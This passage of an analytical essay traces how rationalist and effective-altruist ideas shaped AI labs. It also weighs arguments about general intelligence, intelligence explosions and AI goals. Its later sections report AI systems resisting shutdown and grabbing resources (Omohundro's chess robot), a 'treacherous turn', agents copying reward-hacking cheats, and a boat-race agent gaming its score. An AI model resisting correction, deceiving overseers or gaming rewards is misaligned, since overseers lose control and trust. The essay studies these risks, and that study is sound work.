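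*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, sets out the company's reasons for existing. Anthropic expected rapid progress mainly because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data and computing power. Several of its founders had measured these laws while at OpenAI, which gave them evidence for this belief that neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had supplied.

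The statement's account of the danger is closer to the older literature, since it warns that a powerful AI might pursue goals that conflict with people's. But Anthropic did not adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty of failure. It described three possibilities, in which making AI safe is fairly easy, very hard or practically impossible, and planned its research around not knowing which is true. This different conclusion is some evidence that Anthropic's founders had weighed the argument, but it also allowed the company to keep building AI.

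A more direct link is through the people who worked on Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its model Claude should think and behave. The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. The only others Anthropic credits by name are Holden Karnofsky and the company's co-founders Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan. Carlsmith and Karnofsky had both come from Open Philanthropy, where they helped the funder form its views on AI. Their contributions to the constitution are documented, but any claim about how far their earlier views shaped particular passages is an inference.

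### Texts, money, hiring and forums

The ideas had four main ways into the labs, and the evidence for each varies by company:

| Channel | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Legg took his forecast from Kurzweil (reported) | Altman recommended *Superintelligence* (documented) | The founders knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments (inferred) |
| Money | Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel (reported) | Open Philanthropy granted $30 million in 2017 (documented) | Tallinn led the first funding round (documented) |
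| Hiring | Legg asked applicants about AGI (reported) | Many safety staff were early effective altruists (reported) | Karnofsky and Carlsmith joined from Open Philanthropy (documented) |
| Forums | Legg answered questions for LessWrong (documented) | Sutskever responded to Slate Star Codex (documented) | Most early staff came from the AI safety community (reported) |

Money from people who shared the circle's fears mattered most at the start. Thiel's $2.25 million helped launch DeepMind, but Google later paid $650 million for the company. Anthropic took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google within about three years of its founding. Google and Amazon had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. A lab that once depended on believers may therefore keep its beliefs for years after its investors stop caring about them, which would be a case of imprinting.

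An investor's money doesn't prove that the investor agrees with anyone either. Thiel paid for Yudkowsky's conference, but in a 2025 lecture he described the modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. (Greta is the climate activist Greta Thunberg.)

Forums and career advice reached many more people than the founders' private contacts did. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this channel in 2024. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined how it maintains itself through four activities:

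- web forums and career advice, which bring people in and point them towards jobs;
- forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive;
- research papers on AI safety, many of which circulate on the forums; and
- prize competitions, which reward work on the community's questions.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads books like *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that other members have posted. At each step she meets people who already take AI risk seriously, and the next step is easier if she does too, so nobody has to order her to believe anything.

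Hao gives a similar account of 2021 and 2022, when the forums encouraged members to join the big labs, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, which forum members thought most needed watching from inside. Funding for AI safety research exceeded $100 million in each of those years, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven. New recruits refilled the safety teams that Anthropic's founders had left at OpenAI. They also spread the community's vocabulary through the industry, including "timelines" for forecasts of AGI and "p(doom)" for the chance that it ends in catastrophe.

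This research describes how the channel works but doesn't measure how strongly it affects beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues did not follow real students over time, so they can't say how many changed their minds and how many joined because they already agreed. Someone may also use the term "p(doom)" at work while putting the probability at zero. The community's separation from universities could still make its beliefs harder to correct. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths is having to convince reviewers who don't share your assumptions.

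### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies how AI harms people, and the writer Émile Torres think the labs inherited much more than arguments about risk. In 2024 they argued that the pursuit of AGI descends from seven overlapping ideologies. They call these TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that superintelligence will transform the world), cosmism (the hope that intelligence will spread through space), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

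Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, summarises and builds on the argument. According to Gebru and Torres, the bundle took its idea of intelligence and IQ from the early twentieth-century eugenics movement and forms a second wave of that tradition. Its members hope for a technology that could create a utopia, and they believe that anything so powerful could also destroy humanity. Gebru and Torres think this fear makes them want to build AGI before anyone else does, although it could in principle persuade them to stop.

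Some of the record supports this account. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both Extropians, Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find money, and Altman credits him with a part in OpenAI's founding. In the essay that Sutskever answered, Alexander also argued that intelligence might be easy to increase, partly because selective breeding could raise it in humans, and he mentioned a disputed hypothesis about the genetics of Jewish IQ scores. Sutskever's reply dealt only with takeoff and openness. Alexander's case for a hard takeoff doesn't depend on the breeding argument, because he also relied on how quickly humans outstripped other animals.

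The dates are a problem for the thesis, because AI researchers have wanted to build machines with human-level abilities since the 1950s, long before anyone called themselves an Extropian or an effective altruist. Legg's doctoral thesis grew out of mathematics from the 1960s. By 2010, however, most researchers had stopped talking about human-level AI, so it is easier to defend the narrower claim that people from the bundle helped to revive the goal and fund it.

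Calling seven ideologies a bundle can also hide how much their followers disagree. Globaia, which has mapped the bundle, lists Yudkowsky, Tallinn and Thiel together as figures of Rationalism, although Thiel now uses Yudkowsky as an example of the Antichrist. In a reply that would help Gebru and Torres, Hao argues that the people who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up are "preaching from the same bible", because both treat AGI as almost inevitable and want their own side to control it. This is a fair point about their shared premises, but if Gebru and Torres count both sides of a dispute as support for their theory, they need to say what would count against it.

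People outside the bundle have also come to share some of its beliefs. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, used to think Legg's forecast was crazy. TIME reported that in 2023 both abruptly changed their minds and predicted human-level AI within five to twenty years. Since they had earlier dismissed the forecast, long membership of the circle can't easily explain the change. The language models that appeared in the meantime are a simpler explanation.

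Tracing the origins of the labs' ideas could help to explain which problems they treat as important, though it can't show whether they are right about AI. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook papers on AI ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva attributes the neglect of racism to the field's intellectual roots.

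The sorting rules partly produced that result. The models had to put each paper into one category. Ethics was defined to include discrimination, and safety to cover misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so a paper mainly about racist AI would count as ethics almost automatically. The companies' safety frameworks are better evidence of a narrow scope, since by Silva's account most of them list biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as reasons to act, but not discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. The labs could have taken this scope from Bostrom's idea of existential risk, or chosen it because governments worry about weapons, and the text of a framework doesn't show which.

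## The assumption that intelligence is one general ability that can raise itself

DeepMind set out to build general intelligence, and OpenAI promised to make it benefit everyone. Both goals assume that intelligence is one broad ability, which a machine can have more or less of. The idea of an intelligence explosion adds a second assumption, that a machine with enough of this ability could use it to get more. The first assumption could be true and the second false, because a machine might match people at everything without being any better than they are at improving AI.

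### Legg and Hutter's definition

Shane Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, expressed the first assumption mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that many shared the idea of someone pursuing a goal in surroundings they don't fully know. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

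An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program. An environment is anything that responds with observations and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

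The formula combines the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight:

score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and it can't exceed 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

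The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents for preferring simple explanations too.

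Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can find K for every environment. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, would get the highest possible score, but nobody could build it, for the same reason.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, chess and a switch game that rewards an agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. A chess program earns 0.9 at chess and 0.1 at the switch game, while a simple learning program earns 0.1 and 0.8.

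If the switch game takes 2 bits to describe and chess takes 5, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32:

- chess program: 1/4 × 0.1 + 1/32 × 0.9 ≈ 0.053
- simple learner: 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.1 ≈ 0.203

The learner scores almost four times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

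But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. On a computer with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits and the switch game 5. The weights then swap:

- chess program: 1/32 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.228
- simple learner: 1/32 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.05

The chess program now wins easily, although neither agent has changed.

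Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Switching to another reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and they expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But they admitted that rankings could change and that nobody had found an elegant solution. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, showed that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They also showed that AIXI itself scores badly on some machines.

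### How general intelligence became a target

DeepMind's stated mission was to "solve intelligence", and Legg continued to work on his measure there. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which gives DeepMind as his address, Legg and Joel Veness looked for a practical test based on the formula. They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build general AI would have no reliable way to measure their progress.

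DeepMind's early work resembled the definition. In 2015 it reported training a single learning method on 49 Atari games, using only the screen and the score. Legg had said in 2011 that AGI would probably be close once a machine could learn "a really wide range of games" and transfer what it learned between them. But researchers had long used rewards to train programs, so DeepMind might have chosen games even without his definition.

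OpenAI's charter set a different target, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. This target is based on jobs rather than Legg and Hutter's environments, and on economic value rather than their preference for simplicity. It also sets a threshold, whereas their formula gives a score with no particular point at which a machine becomes "general". Nothing in the charter suggests that OpenAI started from their formula.

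Legg himself has since moved towards a human standard. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the reference machine was "an unresolved part of the whole problem". Since somebody has to choose the weights, he thought it natural to emphasise environments like the ones people live in. By AGI he now means a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. To test for it, he would give the machine a broad set of tasks, then ask people to look for anything that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would call the machine AGI.

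A machine that did most paid work better than people could pass OpenAI's test but fail Legg's if it couldn't follow a family argument or remember yesterday's conversation.

### Objections to the target

Many critics doubt that intelligence is one general ability. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor g. This finding about people need not hold for machines. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

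Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps. The Celsius scale does, because one degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on it. Without such a scale for AI ability, nobody can say whether ability is growing exponentially, because the shape of the curve depends on the chosen benchmark.

Legg's newer definition partly avoids both problems, since it requires a machine to reach human level on every task without combining the results into one number. He also argues for generality directly. He told Patel that an extremely good sequence predictor already solves much of the problem of building a general agent, because only search and a goal need to be added. He sees today's language models as such predictors. Their wide range of skills supports his argument, although the gaps between those skills show that generality comes in degrees.

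Another objection is that the measure hides value choices. *Universal Intelligence* calls the measure "Objective" and states that it depends on no subjective criteria, shortly after conceding that the choice of reference machine can change the ranking. Giving simpler environments more weight is also a choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this weighting. The weights are also extreme, since an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe counts about 10^30 times less. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, because human brains are specialised for the human senses.

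OpenAI's definition also reflects value choices. It gives no weight to caring for one's own children, because nobody pays for it. Any broad measure needs weights, so this is a reason to state and defend them, not to give up on measuring.

Gebru and Torres also criticize the definition's ancestry, as part of their argument that the pursuit of AGI inherited eugenicists' idea of intelligence. Legg and Hutter do quote a statement signed by 52 experts, which they call "a fairly mainstream perspective". The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote it in 1994, and it also makes disputed claims about race and IQ. But Legg and Hutter quote only its general description of intelligence, after drawing their own definition from ten others. Their formula doesn't refer to heredity or human groups, so rejecting the statement's claims about race would not change the formula.

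A third group of critics thinks AGI is a poor goal for research even if it is possible. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should stop treating AGI as its "north-star goal". In their view, the term makes researchers seem to agree when they don't, encourages poor science and hides disputes about values. They want researchers to name more specific goals and let more people help choose them. DeepMind's history gives them some support. AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won two of its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, and Legg told Patel that such projects were not really feeding into AGI. But general-purpose models have become useful in AI research without anyone building a separate program for each task.

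### From Good to Yudkowsky

I. J. Good's 1965 argument was short. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is:

1. People will build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI.
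2. Someone will use it to design a better AI.
3. Each improvement will add enough research ability to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next one.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or slow experiments, will hold the process back for long.
5. Progress in AI research will carry over to other kinds of thinking.
6. Therefore, AI will soon become far more intelligent than people at almost everything.

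The fifth step of the argument depends on intelligence being general. Otherwise, the process might produce a system that was brilliant at AI research but remained mediocre at biology or politics.

Yudkowsky first made this argument as a teenager, using a simple sum. If computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research, the second doubling will take one year, the third six months, and so on. Any number of doublings would take less than four years in total.

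In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he treated the third step as a question to investigate. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes fewer than one more to split, on average, and grows if it causes more than one. For AI, the answer depends on two quantities. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes 12 months, and each further doubling needs three times as much research as the one before:

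- If each doubling multiplies AI's capacity for research by four, the next two take 9 months and 6.75 months. All the later doublings together take no more than another 36 months after the first.
- If each doubling multiplies the capacity by only two, the next two take 18 months and 27 months, and progress keeps slowing down.

An explosion is therefore compatible with ideas getting harder to find, as long as research capacity grows faster than the difficulty.

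Yudkowsky expected that an intelligent machine could make itself more intelligent. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution did not take unusually long to produce them, yet people have built cities and rockets. This suggested to him that modest improvements in a mind can bring large gains. Robin Hanson answers that people owe much of their advantage to culture, because they can pass on what they learn. If so, a single clever machine might gain less from a better design than Yudkowsky thought.

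### Thorstad's objections and Legg's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued against the third and fourth steps. He had worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism, so he knew the literature as an insider.

His argument from diminishing returns uses the history of computer chips. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but economists found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. If AI research is similar, each new gain will need more work than the last.

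The 18-fold increase is less damaging than it sounds because it was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If AI's research capacity doubled whenever chips did, it would grow much faster than the difficulty.

Thorstad's stronger objection is that computing power has grown exponentially, while performance in areas such as chess and weather forecasting has improved much more slowly, in roughly equal steps. If doubling an AI's computing power makes it only slightly better at research, its research capacity may not keep up even with a 15% increase in difficulty. Thorstad adds that the slowest part of a process sets its speed. For example, an AI that designs chips in a day would still have to wait for someone to build the factory.

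Thorstad shows that Good was not justified in saying an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, because the argument depends on how quickly returns diminish, and Good offered no evidence about that. The evidence above doesn't prove that an explosion is impossible, because chess ratings are only a rough guide to research ability, and better algorithms can raise ability without new factories.

In 2011, Legg expected people to do the first scaling up. He allowed that self-improvement might then stall, because even the best algorithms could gain very little from extra computing power. His version gives people more control than Yudkowsky's, since the team doing the scaling can see each step and decide whether to take the next one.

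### What METR and the labs have measured

Data on AI doing AI research now exist, though there were none for most of this argument's history. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

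The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons more than twice as long or less than half as long.

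Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal amounts of progress, which is an example of the problem Lewis describes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

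The models METR tested did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. In one test, the models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can train models automatically on problems with checkable answers, but training them this way to choose a research direction is harder.

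Work inside the labs looks messier than METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics replied that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. The horizon also depends heavily on the required reliability. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, while Naam's figures imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI at 80% reliability.

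The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from Anthropic, which let METR's staff study its research for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

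These results support the second step of the argument, since Anthropic is using AI to improve AI and progress has sped up. They only partly support the first, because AI already does much of the work of designing AI but isn't better than people at the whole job. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can take on tasks lasting a few days under human direction, while people still set the priorities. So far this is closer to Legg's picture of a human team than to a machine that rewrites itself alone.

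On diminishing returns the evidence points both ways. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be adding to researchers' work to double the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast.
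2. Researchers need computers to test ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace of progress. That is the kind of loss Thorstad predicted, but it hasn't cancelled the whole gain.

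METR's results don't show whether the process compounds, because a single speed-up is consistent with either outcome. If AI has doubled the speed of progress and the speed then stays the same, ten years' worth of progress at the old rate will take five years. If every further year's worth doubles the speed again, the first will take six months, the second will take three, and any number of them will take less than a year in total. Cotra warns in a subtitle of superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls that extrapolation naive.

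The fourth step also remains open. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Progress may not carry over to other kinds of thinking either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's tests of judgement suggest the same.

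### Deference or argument?

The reasons people gave at the time suggest that Legg based his view of intelligence on arguments. He and Hutter built their definition step by step, listed its weaknesses and answered critics at length. When a sceptic at a conference called the work obviously wrong without explaining why, one of them chased him down the street to ask. OpenAI's founders recorded fewer of their reasons. The charter defines AGI but gives no argument that general ability is the right goal, and Sutskever discussed a hard takeoff in his 2016 email about openness without saying how likely he thought it was.

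Legg's responses to objections also count in his favour. He accepted that the reference machine was a serious problem and gave up on universal weights. He could still keep AGI as his goal, because a goal based on human abilities doesn't need the formula. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has had a similar test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, so the company can measure part of that argument and could be wrong about it. New evidence also changed outside forecasters' views. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people.

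It is harder to find cases where people changed their view because the thinker they got it from did. Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" rated systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do, much as Legg now does. But Legg co-wrote the paper and co-founded the company, so his colleagues may have been persuaded by him, deferred to him or followed his authority. Many people in the field had moved away from Yudkowsky's view of takeoff speed by 2022.

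METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders now have to defer to METR's judgement. METR grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, was already one of the people the community deferred to most on AI timelines. Their agreement that AI research is speeding up therefore represents fewer independent opinions than it seems to, and only the redacted data could make up for that lack of independence.

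## The assumption that a capable AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend

A rapid rise in AI ability would be far less dangerous if the new systems did only what their makers wanted. All three labs employ alignment researchers because they expect that this won't happen by itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out much of the case for that expectation in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave two of its premises the names they still have, and his book *Superintelligence* took the argument to a wide audience in 2014. It runs roughly like this:

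1. Advanced AI will act as an agent, choosing its actions to reach goals.
2. Intelligence doesn't fix goals. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation (instrumental convergence).
4. The goals people intend are hard to specify, so an AI's final goal will probably differ from them.
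5. Therefore, a sufficiently capable AI will probably gather resources and resist shutdown, at people's expense, for the sake of a goal nobody intended.

Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the four premises has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 95% each, it is about 81%.

### Agents with goals

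Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would end up with consistent preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture in Memphis, he imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles forever without being any better off. Competition tends to remove the inconsistencies that competitors have found and can exploit. Omohundro thought an AI able to rewrite itself would go further and remove every inconsistency it could easily fix. It would then behave as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score of how desirable each outcome is.

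Bostrom accepts most of Omohundro's picture but raises a good objection to this part. An agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money to a clever bookmaker only if it meets one and agrees to bet, and making all its beliefs consistent takes effort. The same seems true of inconsistent preferences, so a capable AI might never become the single-minded maximiser that Omohundro described.

Current models often don't seem to pursue a single goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A fixed goal of getting work accepted could explain that change, but most agents also copied cheats labeled "rejected", which looks more like imitation than the pursuit of a goal.

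Defenders of the argument can reply that companies are deliberately building agents, because customers want AI that finishes long jobs without help. Such an AI has to keep pursuing an aim and get around obstacles until the job is done. It is less clear that its goals will last from one job to the next. The classic argument depends on lasting goals, because an AI with no aim beyond its current task has little reason to gather resources for later use.

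### Intelligence and values

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. That skill does not determine what the goal is, so a superintelligence could use it to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Some philosophers believe that objective moral facts exist and that anyone who fully grasps them will want to act on them. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover morality and become good. Bostrom answers that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

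This reply works largely because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, which also makes the orthogonality thesis weaker than it sounds. If an AI could have almost any goal, it could have the goal of looking after people, as Bostrom says himself. He adds that if designers know how to give an AI the goal they chose, the best prediction is that it will pursue that goal. The thesis removes the hope that intelligence brings kindness, but it doesn't make an unkind AI probable.

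### Resources and shutdown

Omohundro's example of instrumental convergence was a chess robot. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if someone turns it off. If resisting works half the time and means giving up the equivalent of 10 wins, the robot gains an average of 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 wins by resisting, compared with none if it doesn't. It therefore has a reason to resist even if it doesn't fear death or dislike anyone. Omohundro also expected it to break into other machines and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

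A robot built to win one game would have far less reason to resist once it had won. Bostrom doubts that modest goals are a reliable protection. An AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. But he says this would happen only if the extra checks had no downside for the AI, so even a small downside might stop it.

Bostrom also limits the thesis by noting that expansion may not be worthwhile for an AI that can't easily gather and use resources, or for one with rivals of similar power. His case for unlimited expansion is strongest for a superintelligence that nobody can oppose, so it is a poor guide to AI agents that a company runs and supervises on its own servers. Omohundro's claim is also conditional. Bostrom quotes his definition of a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The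 definition doesn't specify how hard a drive is to counteract.

### The difficulty of stating a goal

By 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning about machines with the wrong purpose. Bostrom's book illustrated the problem with a series of instructions that go wrong. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If told not to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

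A real but much milder case came from OpenAI in 2016, when researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, expecting it to race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It scored higher than human players even though its boat kept catching fire and never finished the race.

Today's language models have made Bostrom's examples look dated, because any of them could explain that people who ask for smiles don't want paralysed faces. The usual reply, which restates the orthogonality thesis, is that a system can know what people want without acting on it. That is fair, but it changes the problem. Instead of writing down human values in full, developers now have to train a model to act on values it can already describe, and researchers can measure whether the training works.

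### Goertzel's dissent

Ben Goertzel knew the argument through his work with its proponents. He had employed Legg, co-edited the volume in which Omohundro's paper appeared, and organised a conference at Oxford with Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, a long review essay, Goertzel (2015) accepted that superintelligence is very likely possible and that an AI free to modify itself would probably drift from its original goals. He was much less convinced that it would then wipe out humanity.

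He disliked the words "in principle" in the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He complained that Bostrom's "wide range" of goals could mean 10% of them or 0.01%, and that nobody knew enough to say which. He also suspected that people were projecting the human drive for self-preservation onto machines. He thought the winners of a struggle between AIs might be those that did not care about preserving themselves, because they could design successors quite unlike themselves.

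That last point is not very reassuring, since people could fare badly in a struggle between AIs of any kind. His objection about where AIs come from is better. People around Yudkowsky often said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel answered that people will build and teach real AIs, so we can learn little about them from the range of all possible minds. To argue that unintended goals are probable and not just possible, someone has to show that human training tends to miss its target, and counting the ways it could miss doesn't show that.

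Goertzel was building AGI himself, so he had a reason to favor the reassuring conclusion. And if the uncertainty is as deep as he says, it supports a low probability of disaster no more than a high one. Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. To make progress, Goertzel also suggested experimenting on AIs less intelligent than people to find out when they behave this way. Labs now run roughly this kind of experiment.

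### From friendly AI to human feedback

Yudkowsky wanted what he called friendly AI, a superintelligence that would stay good for people however much it rewrote itself. Goertzel recalls hearing many times, in the institute's early years, that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive smart enough to build one. As the problem came to look harder, MIRI hired young mathematicians to work on its foundations. Their work included decision theory because standard theories treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on, whereas an AI that rewrites itself is part of that world and has to predict what its altered self will do. Goertzel wrote that, by 2015, none of the resulting theorems had any particular practical implications.

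In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out a different agenda. It focused on accidents with real machine-learning systems and argued that researchers could study these without discussing superintelligence. Its running example was an office cleaning robot. Its six authors included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, and Paul Christiano. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

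Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, match three of the paper's five problems to older worries:

| Older worry | Problem in the 2016 paper | The cleaning robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| The paperclip maximiser destroys whatever its goal leaves out | Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase on its way to a mess |
| An AI reaches its goal by deception | Reward hacking | It covers up messes so that it can't see them |
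| People can't supervise a superintelligence | Scalable oversight | It can't ask its owner about every object before throwing it away |

The remaining two problems, exploring safely and coping with unfamiliar conditions, have no such match.

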